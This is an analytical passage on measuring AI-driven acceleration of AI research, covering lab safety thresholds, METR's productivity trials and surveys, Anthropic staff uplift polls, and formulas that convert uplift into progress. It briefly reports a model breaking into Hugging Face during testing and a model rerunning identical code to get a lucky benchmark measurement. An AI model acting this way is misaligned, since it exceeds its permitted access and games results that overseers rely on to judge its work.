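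When OpenAI faced a possible Critical rating in another category, cybersecurity, it partially slowed development and added safeguards but did not stop completely, which gives some idea of what a halt might mean in practice. In August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be at that level, and one of its models had recently broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the framework, so its thresholds for self-improvement may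 change.

### Google DeepMind's two levels

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for acceleration and automation of machine-learning research. A model is at the acceleration level if its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It is at the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Only the acceleration level resembles a progress multiplier. The automation level is more like Anthropic's test of whether AI could replace its research staff, except that the comparison is with a single team.

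### A threefold acceleration as a forecasting question

A forecasting question needs an even more exact definition than a company policy does, because someone must be able to settle the answer later. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to write such a definition for their 2025 pilot study. They surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments or on a public platform).

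The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This would require three times the old exponential growth rate. If effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it would have to grow 729-fold a year. The last qualifying period would begin at the start of 2027.

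The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and that improvements to models after initial training were the most likely to speed up. On the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% but the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have changed both groups' forecasts little, since many forecasters already expected such scores.

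METR's measure of effective compute depends on when two models have "the same performance", which METR found hard to define. Comparing models by how well they predict text, as researchers have often done, misses improvements such as training a model to reason, and no single benchmark works well for models of very different ability. METR therefore based the comparison on an imagined panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other evidence to judge the models' relative economic value. This definition covers more kinds of progress, but two careful panels could disagree.

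The forecasters' written reasons suggest that some of them understood the concepts differently. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were split. The groups also disagreed about the consequences. Superforecasters gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year, a median chance below 0.5%, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. There were only 18 participants, and their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so the percentages are only suggestive. But the study shows that people can agree on a multiplier and still disagree about what it would lead to.

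### The thresholds side by side

| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Size | How long | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI progress (capabilities or researchers' productivity) | 2018–2024 | 2 | One year | AI causes the doubling |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Aggregate capabilities | Expected rate and fastest extended rate, both without significant AI contributions | 2 | No minimum | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
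| OpenAI, High | Researchers' work | The same researchers in 2024 | One engineer assistant each | No minimum | The model's own impact |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Time for a generational improvement | 2024 | 5 | Several months | The model causes the improvement |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | AI progress | Historical rates | Substantial | No minimum | AI use causes the acceleration |
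| METR and the Forecasting Research Institute | Effective compute | 2018–2024 | 3 | Two years | No test |

These differences matter for the invented lab that opened a data centre and adopted AI agents in the same year. Its effective compute doubled three times last year and doubles six times this year. Without the agents, whose researcher uplift is 4, it would double four times this year, if one ignores the extra experiments the new chips make possible.

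Suppose also that the lab's rate was three doublings a year in every earlier period the thresholds use as a baseline, and that its agents cannot yet entirely replace researchers.

| Threshold | What it requires | What the lab has | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026, as productivity | Uplift of 2 | Uplift of 4 | Yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026, as capabilities | 6 doublings a year | 6 | Yes, if AI counts as the cause |
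| Anthropic, July 2026, against the fastest past rate | 6 doublings a year | 6 | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026, against the rate expected without AI | 8 doublings a year | 6 | No |
| OpenAI, High | One assistant per researcher | Uplift of 4 | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | 15 doublings a year | 6 | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | Substantial acceleration through AI | 1.5 to 2 times the baseline | Probably |
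| METR and the Forecasting Research Institute | 9 doublings a year for two years | 6 | No |

The July 2026 threshold requires progress at twice the rate of both baselines, so the lab has not crossed it if the expected rate includes the new data centre. But the policy doesn't specify whether the expected rate should include it. If Anthropic instead projected the old trend of three doublings a year, the lab would meet both conditions. The agents supply two of the three extra doublings, so AI would also plausibly count as a substantial cause.

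On this looser reading, the lab reaches the threshold only because of its data centre. With the same agents but no added compute, it would have reached five doublings a year and stayed below the threshold, even though AI would have caused all of the acceleration. On the stricter reading, the lab with the data centre needs eight doublings a year. Training compute provides two, so the agents would have to raise algorithmic progress from two doublings a year to six, which is a software progress multiplier of 3 rather than the present 2.

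## Trials and surveys of technical workers, 2025 to 2026

A lab whose researchers all use AI can only estimate how fast it would progress without AI. For individual tasks, an experimenter can observe work with and without AI by allowing it on some tasks and forbidding it on others. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 and tried to repeat it later that year. In 2026 it also surveyed technical workers about how much AI helped them. These studies are about individual productivity, so they provide more direct evidence about researcher uplift than about the speed of AI progress.

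### The 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 software developers complete 246 real tasks on open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and when it wasn't, they had to avoid generative AI. Listing the tasks before the coin flip mattered because AI can lead people to write longer code or split their work into more pieces, which would inflate a count of lines or tasks. The developers recorded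 their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

The developers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate adjusts for the forecast difficulty of the tasks, because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder. The developers therefore worked 0.84 times as fast when they could use AI as when they could not.

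The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. In fact, they were slower. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result, and they expected cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

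Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, while the AI struggled with large codebases and lacked unwritten knowledge about them. It was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible. The trial was too small to test these explanations separately.

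The METR study was also too small to show much about any one person. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant's account, gives an individual speedup estimate ranging from −200% to 40%. Domenic Denicola, another participant, spent 4 hours 20 minutes on a task he had expected to take an hour, but he also overestimated some tasks without AI and underestimated others.

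People also misjudge AI's effect on much simpler work. In an experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that simple tasks would take 43 seconds with AI, but the tasks took 86. Participants who had just used AI were more likely to think it made such tasks faster.

The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might already help a lot on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models could speed up even these developers. METR (2026) noted that by May 2026 AI agents could complete some software projects that would take a person days or weeks. The gap between perceived and measured speed may have outlasted the slowdown, but METR knows of no other study comparing a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

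### The attempt to repeat the trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR again assigned tasks at random but paid only $50 an hour. By then, many developers had adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task from written instructions.

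| Trial and developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The last figure matches the 1.04 that Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound in his August 2026 forecast. Both later intervals include no effect. The new developers' projects included smaller and less mature ones, and the first trial suggested AI should help more on such projects. The new developers' estimated speedup was lower, but this could easily be chance.

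METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing. Some people took the middle row to mean that AI now made developers 18% more productive, but Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had not said this.

### Who and what was missing

More developers now refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. People who expect the most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse. If they are also the people AI helps most, the remaining participants benefit less than average and the trial underestimates the speedup. The lower pay probably made refusals more common, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

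Between 30% and 50% of participants also told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared doing too much work without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. One participant avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it, so the data left out tasks that would have shown a tenfold speedup.

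Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each, so her total time falls from 20 hours to 14, a cut of 30%. If she withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up from a trial, the seven she submits go from 14 hours to 12.5, a cut of only 11%. Now suppose AI would halve the time a colleague needs for ten similar tasks, but he refuses to take part. The true cut for the two of them is 40%, but the trial would still find 11%. Random assignment can't correct for these omissions, because it only makes a fair comparison among the tasks people submit.

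Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of theirs. If people tend to give up on tasks that are slow by hand, the measured average time without AI is too short, which again understates how much AI helps.

Agents also made time hard to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Counting all of the agent's running time as work would make work with AI look slower. Other problems, such as differences in the quality of the finished work, could bias the estimate either way.

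METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and that AI likely sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The argument for a lower bound relies on developers' expectations, which were badly wrong in the first trial. But developers only need some idea of which tasks AI helps with most, not how large the speedup is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) made the stronger claim that the data suggested "material acceleration". The interviews with developers support this claim better than the raw figures do.

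METR is considering several other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from choosing which to submit, but those tasks would be less realistic than their own work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back individual tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

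### Value and speed

Even a perfect measurement of time saved can overstate how much more useful work people do, because AI changes which tasks they choose. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on old tasks, which people would have done without AI, from uplift on new tasks, which they choose when they have AI. Greenblatt calls the second "speedup on current work". Uplift in value compares how much people's work is worth with and without AI.

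In one of METR's examples, an engineer writes documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each without AI and one hour with it. The value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so the engineer does best by splitting an eight-hour day evenly between the two tasks. The engineer then produces 4 documents and 0.8 code changes a day without AI, and 4 of each with it.

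| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours without AI, 4.8 with it | 1.67 |
| Value | √(4 × 4) with AI, √(4 × 0.8) without it | 2.24 |
| New tasks | 24 hours without AI, 8 with it | 3 |

Uplift in value falls between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks whenever people know how much AI helps with each task and allocate their time to produce the most value. Uplift on old tasks understates the benefit because it leaves out the gain from switching to code changes, while uplift on new tasks overstates it because nobody would have spent 24 hours on that day's work without AI.

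The gap can be much larger for what METR calls a Cadillac task, one that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, an academic might spend four hours of a 40-hour week building a small website with AI. If the site would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so by this measure the academic is 3.9 times as fast. But without AI they would have skipped the website and spent the four hours on something else. If that would have been equally useful, AI has added nothing to the value of the week.

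In an exploratory analysis of 5,305 transcripts, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken to do the work that seven METR staff members did with Claude Code in January 2026. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent, depending on the person. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between one and about 1.5.

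These figures are closer to an upper bound on uplift than an estimate of it. In a small validation sample, the model's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and the transcripts exclude work done without AI. In a check of eight code changes by one staff member, about 47% of the estimated time without AI was for work the person would not otherwise have done.

### The survey of 349 workers

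METR tried to measure value more directly in a survey between February and April 2026. Its 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years and used AI agents for seven months. METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its own contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, so people with strong or unusual views on AI may be overrepresented.

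The survey asked about value in three ways, and the Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* reproduces the wording. Respondents estimated how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of their current value they could deliver if they lost access to AI. The median answers implied that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. The median answer to a separate question about speed was a multiplier of 3.

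The gap between value and speed is in the direction METR expected, but smaller. The answers about value are not very consistent with each other. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also expect to deliver half as much value without it, but respondents gave noticeably different answers when asked for a fraction. The number of copies should usually be higher than the number of months, since several people can't divide work perfectly, but METR found no clear difference. This suggests that many respondents were not separating extra speed from extra staff.

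Reported gains were higher among people who used AI more, had more experience with it, used Claude Code or Codex, or worked at startups. The Financial Times notes that gains were lower among people who spent less time coding. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They might have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, they might have overcorrected for it, or their work might be less suited to AI. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

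To detect overstatement, METR compared answers to the different questions and removed ten people whose responses had many inconsistencies or impossible values. It also examined the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims that seemed to exceed what agents could do. A fifth probably did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

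The median respondent was also willing to give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That fits with large perceived gains, but METR considers it weak evidence because the answers varied widely and employers, not workers, receive most of the benefit.

None of these checks can detect someone who is consistently too optimistic. Respondents later estimated their median gain in March 2025 at 1.3. Developers in the first trial expected a similar gain at about that time, but METR measured a slowdown. Those developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 divided by 0.84). If the survey's respondents overstated value by as much, a reported gain of 2 would correspond to an actual gain of about 1.3. The correction could be larger or smaller, because the trial involved older tools and estimates of time rather than value.

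### What this implies for AI labs

METR's trials covered only part of what AI researchers do. In the first trial, developers had to break up any task that would take more than two hours, and their tasks included no research planning, meetings or large experiments. Lab staff might gain more from AI than these developers because they may use new models before the public does. They might gain less where their work depends on judgment about experiments that nobody has run before. The studies can't show which effect is larger.

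Individual gains can also shrink inside an organisation. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output did not rise by as much. When firms used AI agents, code review became a bottleneck because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. AI labs could face the same problem, and they also have to wait for compute to run experiments.

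But asking employees about their own work will also miss part of AI's contribution if agents run research projects with little human involvement, or if a lab reorganises itself around them. METR regards even a correct estimate of AI's value to individual workers as only a proxy for faster AI progress.

The studies are more useful as a check on lab staff's self-reports. Researchers who feel twice as fast may be much less than twice as productive. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and prioritise surveying managers or productivity researchers over individual staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also proposes staff surveys to track the automation of AI research, but its sample questions ask for the percentage speedup and the hours saved each week. Anthropic already polls its staff, though METR (2026) found that one such survey provided little evidence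 about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

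## Anthropic's staff surveys and the step from faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much Claude, its family of AI models, increases their productivity. The typical answer rose from about 2x in February 2026 to about 4x in March and about 12x by autumn. These are among the few public figures for AI productivity gains inside a leading AI lab, but they are hard to compare because the samples and questions changed. Even if they are accurate, they measure how much faster people work, and estimating how much this speeds up AI progress requires further uncertain assumptions.

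### Staff estimates from 2 to 12

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its staff in August 2025, when its most capable models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The staff reported a productivity gain of about 50%, or a multiplier of 1.5.

The survey for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was much smaller, covering 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, a document on testing and safety that accompanies a release. Estimates of productivity uplift ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. An uplift of 100% means twice the productivity, so the median is a multiplier of 2, the mean is 2.5 and the range is 1.3 to 8. A few high answers raised the mean, which would be about 115% without the highest one. The median is therefore the better summary, though with so few people it could easily have come out differently.

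Anthropic deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles in the survey, whereas its earlier surveys concentrated on heavy users and found larger gains. Heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model may not know it well enough to judge it.

Anthropic ran the February survey mainly to find out whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 respondents said it probably could or already did. Some of the five had also reported very little uplift, which seemed inconsistent, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either been thinking of a different or easier standard or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the count fell to zero. The uplift estimates may have been just as sensitive to how respondents understood the question.

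In the system card for Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected organisations, Anthropic reported that technical staff gave widely varying estimates of their productivity compared with "zero AI assistance", with a geometric mean of about 4. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later described what appears to be the same poll. In March 2026, 130 people from across the research teams estimated how much output they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was also about 4.

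The geometric mean of three answers is the cube root of their product. It suits multipliers because very high answers affect it less than they do an ordinary mean. If three people answered 1, 4 and 16, the ordinary mean would be 7, but the geometric mean and the median would both be 4. The geometric mean and the median also agreed in the March poll, so a few enthusiasts probably did not produce the result. The medians, which were 2 in February and 4 in March, are the right figures to compare. Comparing February's ordinary mean of 2.5 with March's geometric mean of 4 would understate the rise.

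However, a better model may not explain the whole rise. The March poll covered research teams, while Anthropic deliberately included people outside those teams in the February survey. The March question also specified a baseline of no AI. Anthropic described the February figures only as uplift "from the use of" Opus 4.6, so some respondents may have compared it with the AI tools they had before.

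Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic gave no corrected figure. If its staff overstated their productivity by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true figure would be about 2.7. Anthropic still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

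Workers elsewhere gave lower estimates for the same month. In METR's survey, the median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of respondents' work by 2 and their speed by 3. Respondents expected the value multiplier to reach 2.5 by March 2027. The speed figure is more comparable to Anthropic's question about output, though Anthropic's staff also had a stronger model than the public did.

By autumn, the estimate at Anthropic had risen from 4 to about 12. In June, Anthropic had judged that the AI research abilities of its newer model Mythos 5 were on the expected trend and remained well below those of its engineers. Some of the increase surely reflects better models. But as agents take on longer projects, people also find it harder to imagine doing the same work by hand, which probably makes their estimates less reliable.

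### Greenblatt's case for a lower figure

The March question avoids one problem that METR found with reported speedups. It concerns projects that people would have done anyway, so software that nobody would have written by hand should not inflate the answers. But "output" can mean different things. If every researcher produced four times as many research findings, algorithmic progress would be about four times as fast. Even if only half of AI progress came from algorithms, overall progress would be 2.5 times as fast, but Anthropic estimated that it was less than twice as fast. Anthropic must therefore have understood the answers to be about people's own work, such as writing code and analysing data, rather than about discoveries.

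In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt read the answer as a serial labour acceleration, which covers meetings and thinking as well as coding. He thought a fourfold acceleration very unlikely in April 2026. His own estimate, which he described as low-confidence and low-precision, was about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. In a discussion of the essay, he put the figure for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, at about 1.3.

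Greenblatt based his estimate partly on his own use of the models and on conversations with Anthropic employees. He believed that reasonably well-informed employees who had thought about the question in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Outsiders cannot check this. The poll was also hard to check when he wrote, because Anthropic had not published the question's wording or how long people had spent on it, and the model was not publicly available.

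Other parts of the Mythos Preview system card are consistent with a lower figure. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Because Anthropic mainly followed up positive claims, it could have missed contributions that nobody reported. But the enthusiasm behind the claims may well have affected the poll too, since people answered it around when they were getting to know the model.

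The system card also gives an example of output with little value. After optimising a piece of code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. A simple count of experiments would make that session look extremely productive.

Greenblatt also said that if he came to believe in an uplift of 4, he would shorten his median time until an Automated Coder from 4 years to about 1.3, and his median time until AI matched human researchers at AI research from 5 years to about 2.5. This would mostly be because so large an uplift would mean existing models were already closer to those milestones than he had thought, and less because the uplift would speed up progress.

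These consequences might be true, so they are not evidence against an uplift of 4. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That is closer to the forecast Greenblatt said he would adopt than to the one he held in April. But the forecasters were responding to several more months of progress, so their change of mind does not show that the uplift was already 4 in the spring.

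A reader of the essay on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that people who worked four times as fast by hand would still write less code than people with AI, and would spend more of their time on other things. The definition of serial labour acceleration allows for this, because it only requires that the company do equally well in both cases. But an employee cannot work out the acceleration just by thinking about how much faster AI makes their usual tasks.

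For this reason, Greenblatt cared less about an unbiased sample of staff than about reaching employees who understood the different notions of uplift and were interested in AI forecasting. He would have preferred an outside organisation to run the survey. Surveying such employees should reduce careless answers, but people who follow AI forecasting may also share assumptions that make their estimates agree whether or not they are accurate.

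### The conversion formula

To convert uplift into progress, Greenblatt starts by assuming that if everyone at a company worked four times as fast and the company had four times as much experiment compute, its research would go four times as fast. This assumption concerns the rate of progress at one moment, so it leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. It also doesn't account for four times as many chips being slightly less useful than chips that run four times as fast.

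If people speed up and compute stays the same, research speeds up by less. How much less depends on how well extra labour can make up for scarce compute. Greenblatt represents this with a Cobb-Douglas function, the same kind of function that Kwa used for coding and researchers' other work:

software progress multiplier = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1 because of the premise that research goes four times as fast when both inputs quadruple. With fixed compute the second factor is 1, so only the first matters. Each doubling of researchers' speed then multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. An uplift of 4 is two doublings, which makes algorithmic progress about 2.14 times as fast. (Greenblatt gives this as roughly 2.15.)

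The next step accounts for training compute, which keeps growing at its old pace. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so

overall progress multiplier = 2/3 × software progress multiplier + 1/3.

With a software multiplier of 2.14, this gives 1.76, which he rounds to 1.75.

To double overall progress, the software multiplier has to reach 2.5, because two thirds of 2.5 plus one third is 2. That requires a researcher uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. Greenblatt's own estimate of researcher uplift, 1.55, would make algorithmic progress about 1.27 times as fast and overall progress about 1.18 times as fast.

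Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar figure on the Dwarkesh podcast in February 2026, saying that coding models provided a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. If he meant the speed of overall progress, Greenblatt's formula gives a researcher uplift of about 1.45 to 1.6, but if he meant the speed of the staff's work, the uplift was only 1.15 to 1.2. Both ranges are below the median of 2 from that month's staff survey, which suggests that Amodei was also discounting what employees reported or was measuring something broader.

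### How much depends on the exponents

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the overall progress multiplier for each, again assuming that algorithms make up two thirds of progress.

| Researcher uplift | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt, April) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
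| 2 (staff median, February) | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| 4 (staff median, March) | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 12 (staff estimate, autumn) | 1.74 | 2.95 | 4.13 |

The March answers would imply that AI was already doubling the speed of progress if the exponent is 0.7, but increasing it by only a third if the exponent is 0.3. The uplift needed for a doubling varies even more, from 3.7 with the high exponent to 21 with the low one.

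One way to judge the exponents is to imagine a lab that loses 90% of its experiment compute but keeps all its staff. Its algorithmic progress would continue at about 35% of the old rate if the labour exponent were 0.55, at 20% if it were 0.3, and at 50% if it were 0.7. The AI 2027 poll asked nearly the same question. The median answer was 60%, which the authors adjusted to 40%. These figures correspond to labour exponents of about 0.78 and 0.6.

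This weakly supports an exponent at or above Greenblatt's central value. The evidence is six people's guesses about cuts they had not experienced. As in the comparison of slow and fast companies, the effect of a loss may also be a poor guide to the effect of a gain.

With Greenblatt's central exponent, the autumn uplift figure of 12 would make overall progress nearly three times as fast, but the AI Futures Project inferred a multiplier of only 1.7 from METR's assessment of Anthropic. A labour exponent of about 0.29 would explain the gap, as would a true uplift of about 3.7 that staff had overstated by a factor of three. The speed of progress alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same speed.

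### Why estimates for a doubling range from 5 to 40

Anthropic used a much less optimistic conversion in April. It estimated that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would require uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than it observed, or about 40. It explained that progress also depends heavily on compute, since researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. It did not publish the elasticity it used, which plays the same role as the labour exponent in Greenblatt's formula.

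Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate. He calculated that an uplift of 5.3 would be enough, and he understood the AI Futures Project's timelines model to require about 8. In the Redwood Research essay, he suggested that Anthropic might be basing decisions on its own model of takeoff, which could make it worry less than the public models would. If so, he wanted the company to publish the model or let outsiders review it privately.

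Much of the difference between 5.3, 8 and 40 can come from the assumed labour exponent and the assumed share of progress that comes from algorithms.

| Labour exponent | Share of progress from algorithms | Uplift needed to double overall progress | Overall multiplier at an uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 3.7 | 2.09 |
| 0.55 | 2/3 | 5.3 | 1.76 |
| 0.55 | 1/2 | 7.4 | 1.57 |
| 0.3 | 2/3 | 21 | 1.34 |
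| 0.3 | 1/2 | 39 | 1.26 |

Attributing half of progress to algorithms instead of two thirds is enough to raise the figure from 5.3 to nearly 8. Kokotajlo and Lifland made that assumption in their 2025 forecast. The AI Futures Model treats coding, research taste and experiment compute separately and may reach 8 in a different way. But its figure and Greenblatt's could differ this much even if both used the same estimate of how much algorithmic progress speeds up when researchers work faster.

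Anthropic's figure of 40 requires the same half share and a labour exponent of about 0.3. Neither assumption is extreme. Anthropic's July policy uses an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency grow equally fast, and 0.3 is the low end of Greenblatt's range. But both assumptions have to be true at once, and a lab where they were would lose about four fifths of its algorithmic progress if it lost nine tenths of its experiment compute.

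There is another way to arrive at 40. A Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling, so with enough uplift, research can go as fast as one likes. Greenblatt thinks the truth lies somewhere between this and a CES function (short for constant elasticity of substitution) in which labour cannot replace compute so easily, though he expects it to be closer to Cobb-Douglas. He trusts his formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. For example, with fixed compute a CES function could take the form

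software progress multiplier = (0.55 × uplift^−0.8 + 0.45)^−1.25.

For small speedups, this gives almost the same results as Greenblatt's formula. At an uplift of 4, overall progress is still about 1.5 times as fast if algorithms make up two thirds of it. But it takes an uplift of 40 to double overall progress, and even infinitely fast researchers could not raise the multiplier above about 2.1. No evidence supports the value of −0.8, which serves only to reproduce Anthropic's figure of 40. If something like this function is right, even a large early uplift is weak evidence that progress can keep accelerating, because researchers will soon be waiting for experiments almost all the time.

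Anthropic may also have had a longer period in mind. Greenblatt's formula gives the immediate effect of an uplift. Since sustaining a faster pace takes more and more labour, a lab would need an uplift of more than 5.3 to keep progress at twice its old rate for a year or longer. Anthropic mentions diminishing returns over time as one reason why doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling productivity.

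Finally, the 40 may refer to survey answers rather than to true uplift. Greenblatt would accept Anthropic's estimate if it meant that progress might double once staff reported 40 in a loosely worded poll. He estimates that when staff reported a gain of 3 (from 1 to 4), the true gain was 0.55, or about 18% of the reported gain. If that proportion stayed the same, a reported uplift of 40 would mean a true uplift of about 8. But nobody knows whether the proportion is stable, and it could easily change as staff become more used to working with agents.

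If the autumn figure of 12 were a true serial labour acceleration, it would be more than enough to double the pace of progress by Greenblatt's central estimate or the AI Futures Project's estimate of 8, but less than a third of what Anthropic's April estimate requires. Yet Anthropic said in November that it might soon meet its threshold of a doubling. The April estimate was for a doubling through productivity alone, so the two statements are compatible if extra compute or new methods supply much of the acceleration. Otherwise, the April estimate was probably too high.

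### Applying the conversion to Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic had to judge whether AI assistance was responsible for a recent speedup in its models' progress, which meant estimating how much its researchers' uplift had accelerated that progress. On its internal index of benchmark scores, the models' capabilities had improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. If AI assistance had caused a doubling, that would have crossed Anthropic's safety threshold.

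Researchers built Mythos Preview with the help of earlier models, so its own uplift of 4 is the wrong figure here. The median of 2 for Opus 4.6 is more relevant, but is probably still too high, since Anthropic's staff did at least some of the work before they had that model. An uplift of 2 gives overall multipliers of 1.15 to 1.42 under Greenblatt's three exponents. Even if the staff's estimates were accurate, AI assistance would therefore explain only part of the measured acceleration. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that advances by human researchers were the main cause. Anthropic based that conclusion mostly on interviews with the people involved, and shared the details only with outside reviewers because publishing them would reveal too much about its research.

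Anthropic also argued that if AI had caused the acceleration, earlier models would have been responsible, not Mythos Preview. Greenblatt considered this backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more. He called the issue minor to moderate. By the staff's estimates, the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview doubled researcher uplift from 2 to 4. With Greenblatt's central exponent, that would raise the overall multiplier from 1.31 to 1.76 for whatever Anthropic built next.

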